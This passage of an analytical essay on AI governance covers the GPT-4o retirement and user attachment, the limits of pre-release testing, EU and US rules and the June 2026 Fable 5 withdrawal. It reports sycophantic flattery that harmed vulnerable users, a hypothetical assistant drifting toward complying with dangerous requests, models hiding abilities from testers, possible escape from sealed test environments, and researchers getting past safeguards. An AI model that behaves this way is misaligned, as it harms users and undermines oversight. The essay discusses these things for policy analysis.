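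Business and education customers had longer to adjust. They could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can still use two versions through OpenAI's programming interface until OpenAI shuts them down on 14 January 2027, after three months' notice.

### Attachment as entrenchment

Collingridge's examples took decades to become entrenched, and much of what held them in place was physical, such as roads, refineries and power stations. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for only 451 days when OpenAI first removed it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Its users had built very little that anyone could see, but they stood to lose a familiar way of working or a relationship, and that was enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision within a day.

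Some of this resembles older forms of entrenchment. People had learned the model's quirks and built working methods around them, much as engine makers design for the fuel that filling stations sell. A refinery can replace that fuel with another that meets the same specification, but a user who is emotionally attached to a model may refuse any substitute, however good. One protester in Lai's study, who had given the chatbot a name and a character, wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui".

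Refiners could take the lead out of petrol and leave drivers with the car they wanted, but OpenAI needed to reduce the same qualities that users loved in GPT-4o, its warmth and its readiness to agree with them, because they were also the source of the harm. Someone the model was harming might therefore be among those who most wanted to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety problem in itself, because a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training that rewards what users like is enough to cause this, even if the model has no wish to survive.

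That argument can make it too easy to dismiss the protesters. Many had practical complaints, and some believed that GPT-4o had helped them through serious illness. One man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Fortune (2026) quoted a clinical psychologist, Stephanie Johnson, as saying that some users would grieve as they would for a friend. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but here the protesters wanted the model back while bereaved families were suing over what it had said.

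Better notice might make such a withdrawal easier. Lai found that 52% of the posts that described the change as forced on users also appealed to users' rights, against 15% of posts with little or no such language. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so the difference is suggestive at best. The second retirement is a rough test, because OpenAI announced it in advance and had alternatives ready. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that activity still peaked around the final removal. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

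GPT-4o was still far easier to remove than the petrol car. OpenAI always had the technical ability to switch it off, and the protest delayed its retirement by six months rather than decades. Meanwhile, the company improved the successors until most customers had switched by choice. The rest stayed attached to GPT-4o for longer, and in October 2026 campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish its weights as an archive, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That would spare OpenAI the expense of running the model, but published weights can't be recalled, so the company would give up its remaining control over a model it considers hard to make safe.

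### What only real use can show

A test before release can examine thousands of answers and still miss harms that build up over many conversations. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. The student's mood and decisions may slowly change even though each reply would pass a standard safety test.

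Developers can simulate part of this by having software play the user in a conversation of several hundred messages. This would be useful because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. But a simulated user doesn't sleep or have friends, so it can't show what months of conversation do to a person.

In the autumn of 2024, several months after GPT-4o became available, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied ChatGPT users. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and also followed 981 people who had agreed to use the chatbot daily for a month. The researchers found that its humanlike voice made no difference to people's emotional well-being. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

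The researchers published these findings in March 2025, a month before the flattering update. The findings don't establish that heavy use caused the trouble, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. To settle this, a developer would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot more or less, and follow them for longer than a month.

Detecting rare effects requires far more people than any such study can recruit. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 people would have about a 50% chance of including nobody with such signs. If a new version raised the rate to 0.10%, a developer would need to compare roughly 150,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false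 alarm.

Only a service with many customers can supply that many participants, and half of them would use the worse version during the trial. The 0.07% estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because some people show signs of psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare versions, or compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

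Real use also changes as people find new purposes for a model. OpenAI says that a year before the faulty update, it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But its staff had encountered the problem in 2020, when people fell in love with chatbots on Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Nobody knew in 2020 how many people would treat a general-purpose assistant in the same way, or which change to the model would make the problem worse. The information problem was narrower than in Collingridge's account of the car, where nobody had imagined the harm.

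### When a test result expires

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before the final tests, so the results apply until the next update. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. OpenAI did not announce the faulty one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that the difficulty would grow if models kept learning while people used them. In continual learning, a model's weights change in response to its conversations, whereas a chatbot's memory stores notes about a user without changing the weights. A company can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from the weights.

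Suppose a programming assistant refuses dangerous requests, and users often object that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that saying yes usually satisfies people. If it refused 95% of dangerous requests when evaluators tested it, and that rate then fell by 1% of its current value each week (both figures are invented), it would refuse about 73% after 26 weeks (0.95 × 0.99²⁶). The test result would then be badly wrong, even though nobody had attacked the model or decided to weaken it.

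The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs another test. In the example, each week's model differs from the previous week's by less than one percentage point, so a weekly comparison might never trigger a new test. Comparing each model with the version that evaluators tested, with a limit of five points, would trigger one after six weeks.

The article also suggests keeping logs of what a model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that produce safe behaviour, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. With frequent testing, a model that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests.

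In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for leading models. GPT-4o was under a slower form of the same pressure, because OpenAI used people's reactions to train the next version. But OpenAI still had to decide whether to launch that version, which gave testers a chance to object, and it could go back to a saved one. With continual learning, there would be no launch decision unless a developer deliberately built in pauses, and going back to an old copy would erase everything useful the model had learned since.

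### Keeping track of the gaps

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. *Position*, a paper on "AI safety debt", extends the idea to safety, defining the debt as the cost of closing the gaps between an AI system's current safety approach and the one it needs. This debt is harder to manage than technical debt because AI systems' abilities and uses change unpredictably, and closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Much of the harm also falls on third parties, and attackers or AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

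OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy fits the definition. The gap mattered little while people mostly used ChatGPT for homework and recipes. It became more serious as they began to confide in the chatbot, even before OpenAI changed the model. A company could keep a register of such gaps, recording when someone noticed each one and what use would make it dangerous. With such a register, the testers who felt uneasy in April 2025 could have pointed to the missing test. But a register can include only the gaps that someone has noticed, and a company could keep recording them without closing any.

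*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find gaps by studying people who use a system. The name comes from the first letters of the method's six stages. The table follows the paper's example of a school worried that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot, and adds some invented details.

| Stage | What evaluators do | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask the people affected what matters to them | Teachers fear that pupils will stop using their own judgement |
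| Identify | Turn the concern into something they can observe, and choose methods | Decide to count how often pupils accept an answer unchecked |
| Represent | Run the study with suitable people in realistic conditions | Pupils and teachers use the chatbot in lessons |
| Compare | Combine the different kinds of evidence | Set transcripts beside pupils' accounts of what they did |
| Learn | Explain the findings to those who must decide | The head teacher receives a short report |
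| Extend | Keep monitoring, and involve experts when circumstances change | The school repeats the count each term |

The method starts from a concern, not from the data a company already collects. OpenAI had plenty of data on whether people returned to ChatGPT, but couldn't tell from it whether the assistant was useful or just flattering. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams lack the resources to do this work alone, since it needs large and varied groups of people over a long time. The school also doesn't control the model, so if the developer updates it halfway through the year, the autumn and spring counts will describe different chatbots.

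### Who can act on the findings

A school can restrict a chatbot or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain a hosted model. The developer also holds most of the evidence, but has to search it for the right things. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

Companies can also be slow to act on findings. After the study with MIT, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break from very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to withdraw, so weak evidence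 should have been enough to try it. After the April rollback, OpenAI gave its testers more authority by promising to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

The more drastic the measure, the stronger the evidence it needs. Suppose software scans conversations for signs of psychosis or mania, catches 90% of the users who show them, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. OpenAI's estimated rate implies that 700 in a million users show such signs. The software would flag 630 of them, along with about 10,000 other people, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct. Warnings with that accuracy could justify a gentler tone or a suggestion to seek help, but hardly a call to the police. The scanning also reduces every user's privacy.

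For the company, the main drawback of a correction is that people may use the product less. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

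People outside the company can do some of the checking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found the newer model better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. They could test both models by talking to them but could not see what happened to ChatGPT's users. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose some of that evidence and pay for harm, but they begin only after someone has been hurt.

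## European and American rules on when to test, and the argument for waiting

A legislature can require testing before anyone is harmed, without waiting for a lawsuit, but it has to decide at what stage of a model's development or use the duty starts, usually before there is much evidence. The European Union has put such duties into law and has since postponed some of them. The American government has relied mainly on voluntary testing, but in June 2026 it made one company withdraw two models that were already in use.

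### What the EU requires, and when

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a law about particular uses of AI. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and adopted the Act in June 2024.

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power before a large run, so this duty can arise before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

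The Act sets no timetable for tests, but a code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to one. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market, and lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of computing, a stage of development or a widening of access. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a similar approach, but the code is tied to a law. Each developer still chooses its own trigger points, and the Commission generally gets the full report on a model only around the time of release.

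These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a prototype that its maker never meant to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, may fall outside it.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A provider must show that the finished system meets the requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial change. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August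 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists simplification, a lighter burden and "acknowledged implementation challenges" as the reasons for the change. One challenge was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had ignored the deadline lost nothing, so companies may be slower to prepare for the next one.

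The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, since 2 December 2026 nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that makes intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or one that makes child sexual abuse material.

The harm was well known by then. In 2019 an app called DeepNude turned photographs of women into fake nudes, and in 2023 schoolboys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a similar tool on pictures of local girls. Lawmakers could have put the ban in the original Act. In 2024 they required member states to criminalise the sharing of such images, but the tools stayed on sale. Neither half of the Collingridge dilemma explains the delay very well, because there was already evidence of harm and few respectable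 businesses depended on the apps. The ban took effect little more than four months after publication. It still can't affect copies of image models that people have already downloaded.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Developers may also ask about a model that is still under development. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

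The length of the window changed during drafting. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order built on tests that companies already allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models to the Commerce Department's testing centre since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that this made coercive powers unnecessary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements the same month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

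The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three possible gaps in the voluntary approach: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order's tests also concern only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in some other way would not qualify.

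### The withdrawal of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, a US government directive under export control law barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls of this kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

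The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

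Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small, and the government did not explain its concern in its letter.

The order took effect within hours, but this need not contradict Collingridge's claim that late control is slow and costly, because the order was late only in the model's life cycle. It came three days after launch, when hardly any business could have come to depend on Fable 5 and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. It applied to one company's newest product rather than to a use of AI that offices had organised their work around.

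If Anthropic's tests are right, removing the ability itself would have meant also withdrawing older models from customers who did depend on them. If a developer had published a model's weights, withdrawing it would not have worked at all. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

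The government could control Fable easily but seems to have known little about the danger, which matches Collingridge's description of a technology's early stage. Its decision was fairly corrigible, since it took 18 days to reverse. The new filter is a longer-lasting effect, and Anthropic says it blocks harmless programming requests more often.

The order also affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the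 same conclusion about licensing.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that by October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without seeing the framework, companies could not prepare for it and critics could not point out its mistakes. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He said officials had dismissed the risks, hired none of the experts they needed, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports.

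A government that plans to wait and then act quickly therefore has to prepare early. It needs people who can judge a report like Amazon's in a day or two, and a published standard to judge it by. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

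In September the White House returned to voluntary measures. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "police yourselves" as one of the accord's terms.

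### Proposals to act earlier

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to develop and require safety guarantees before development starts. Like METR, he says that tests before release come too late for some dangers. He adds that these tests can miss abilities that a model hides or shows only in use.

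Janků's reasons partly undermine his remedy. If a finished model can hide abilities from its testers, a developer can hardly guarantee the safety of a model that does not yet exist. A ban on a type of design is more practical, because an inspector can check a design from its plans, as Collingridge's engineer could with a power station. One proposal that Janků cites would restrict agents that plan over long periods. But a government would still have to identify the dangerous designs correctly at the stage when it knows least about them.

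MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, make a proposal that requires less foresight. Citing the summer's incidents, in which models harmed outsiders during testing, they want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based research protocols. A protocol might require isolation from the internet and constant monitoring. Policymakers can see that an unmonitored hacking test is a bad idea without predicting what the next model will be able to do. MacCarthy and Beier admit that a sufficiently powerful model might escape even the best sealed environment anyone can build. They also think companies can't solve the problem by slowing down individually, because each fears losing permanently to its rivals.

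Other lawyers want better information first. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute for law and AI, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally, all to be "in place before the next major incident".

The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the leading companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. He proposes a law with five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarises:

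- Developers would assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, not just at release.
- The government or licensed testers could block a release or internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
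- Companies could not train or deploy models past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

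Suppose each model takes 120 days to build with its predecessor's help. Waiting 14 days before using the predecessor would stretch that to 134 days and slow progress by about 10%. A 60-day wait would slow it by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real slowdown would be smaller, since developers could keep working with the older model. In July, some outside testers had only days with a new model. The two longer waits would give them two or three months before developers used it to build its successor.

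| Rule or proposal | When it takes effect | What someone must know by then |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Trigger points in development, full assessment before sale | How this model does in tests |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Before sale of a finished system | Whether it is fit for a stated use |
| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | How well this model can hack |
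| Export controls of June 2026 | After release | That a safeguard has failed |
| MacCarthy and Beier | During development and testing | How earlier tests went wrong |
| Amodei | From the start of training | Whether a model is a significant advance |
| CFG | Before development | Which designs are too dangerous to build |

### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this rests on a mistaken view of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into products and get people to adopt those products. If so, institutions will be able to learn as AI spreads.

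Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that repairs its software and keeps good backups is safer from attackers whichever AI model they use, and it benefits even if the model people fear is never built. Limits on developers help only if someone has identified the right danger. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

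The argument for waiting is strongest for harms that depend on adoption, such as lost jobs. It is weaker for the incidents of summer 2026, which did not depend on customers. Adoption can also happen quickly. Within 15 months, users had grown so attached to GPT-4o that they made OpenAI bring it back. Still, resilience can help even when a harm doesn't depend on adoption. Hugging Face contained the attack on it before OpenAI knew about the attack.

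In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the chartered engineer prof serious (2026) objects to rules based on speculation about harm, but not to precautions with a credible technical basis. Speculative rules may restrict the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. They may also protect existing firms and let officials feel they have acted while duller but real problems go unattended. The people who would have benefited from a product that was never built can't complain, because they don't know who they are.

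The engineer's alternative is an observatory with access to data on how people use a technology, reports of accidents and near misses, and direct contact with bodies that can act fast. It could act on evidence from tests before anyone came to harm. This is close to what Collingridge wanted, but it would still place demands on companies. A legislature would have to give the observatory the right, early on, to see data that companies prefer to keep private.

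Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who thinks people should generally be free to innovate without asking permission, criticises the Collingridge dilemma. He regards it as a version of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law, that also implies a solution. He argues that anyone who says control is easy early and hard later is already suggesting that new technologies be controlled early. Thierer is right about how some people use the dilemma, but Collingridge distrusted early predictions and wanted reversible decisions instead.

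Critics also question who gains from Amodei's plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. This means companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually to keep out competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some people who don't oppose regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

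The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A rival close behind Anthropic would have to pay for evaluators and audits just as it caught up. But the plan would exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would most affect whichever company kept producing the most capable models, which could well be Anthropic. A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal would work, but they are a good reason to let someone else write the details.

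Foreign competition is a harder problem for the plan. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. If Chinese developers did not slow down and each wait delayed American developers for its full length, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei proposes combining the plan with tighter export controls and talks with China, so the plan's success depends partly on the Chinese government, which American law doesn't bind.

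### When the rule is hard to change

Rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. Companies hire staff to comply, auditors sell certificates, and engineers design products around the requirements, so all of them have something to lose if the rule changes. The engineer who proposed the observatory adds that a rule made while a technology is immature can shape its design, and that repealing the rule may be much easier than undoing its technical consequences. A repeal of the EU's high-risk rules in 2035 would not by itself change software companies had spent eight years building to satisfy them.

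The Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can loosen a rule, but slowly. They took eight months to postpone duties that had not yet begun, even though few people had an interest in keeping the old date. The American order of 12 June was quicker to reverse because a few officials had decided it, which is also why its critics distrust it. A legislature can get some of that speed and still have public rules by setting an expiry date, so that a measure lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The AI Act has a milder version of this, requiring the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change.

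### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

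The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's but differs on the danger of acting late. Collingridge worried that a technology would be hard to change by the time people understood it. The evidence dilemma would remain even if a government could switch off any model at any moment, because the harm might happen before anyone knew there was a reason to do so. Conversely, Collingridge's dilemma can arise with a slow technology and plenty of time to collect evidence, as it did with the car. The experts also see entrenchment as a danger of early rules, whereas Collingridge mainly described it as a property of technologies.

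Officials in the Fable case had almost no problem with control, since they could remove the model in an afternoon. Their difficulty was deciding whether one report was enough evidence to justify removing it. Making technology more corrigible does little to help with that decision. Getting better evidence sooner would help, as would reducing the consequences of being wrong.

The pacing problem makes both dilemmas worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in the four years to 2026, AI went from hardly producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the biggest AI developers. Congress could let a regulator skip some of the usual procedures to keep up, but those procedures give outsiders a chance to object.

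### Disagreements about facts, and about who pays

Some of these disputes are about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly, while Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development. Evidence will come to support one view over the other, and some may already exist. Researchers can also check whether 30 days is long enough for government testers by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they find in that time.

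Suppose a rule costs developers and their customers 10 units, and would prevent 40 units of damage to other people if the danger were real. If p is the probability that it is real, the rule is worthwhile when 40p is greater than 10, or when p is above 25%. If an observatory could notice the harm in time to prevent half of it, the expected damage from waiting would be only 20p, and the rule would be worthwhile only when p was above 50%. People who disagree about p, or about how fast the observatory would work, disagree about facts, but other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about the facts.

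Suppose a developer would pay all 10 units for the rule but only a quarter of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. It compares 10 with 10p, so it won't want the rule unless the danger is certain. Someone who could suffer the damage and would pay nothing for the rule will want it at any probability above zero. The two can therefore disagree about the rule even if they have the same estimate of p. Making developers liable for all the damage would bring their interest closer to everyone's, if they could afford to pay and a court could trace the harm to them.

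The same calculation can include the cost of rules that are hard to repeal. If nobody can repeal the rule and it costs 10 units a year for five years, the total of 50 exceeds the 40 units of damage, and the rule is a mistake even if the danger is real. If it expires after one year, it costs 10, as before. Supporters of early action should therefore care a good deal about how easily a rule can end, and opponents have less reason to resist one that ends soon.

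Both sides support incident reporting. The engineer who distrusts speculative rules wants reports of near misses, Arnold wants those reports to be mandatory, and Amodei would make companies disclose serious incidents. Reporting takes staff time and embarrasses companies, but it doesn't stop anyone from building anything. It probably has to be compulsory, because a near miss leaves no victim who could sue, and outsiders would otherwise learn of it only if the company decided to tell them.
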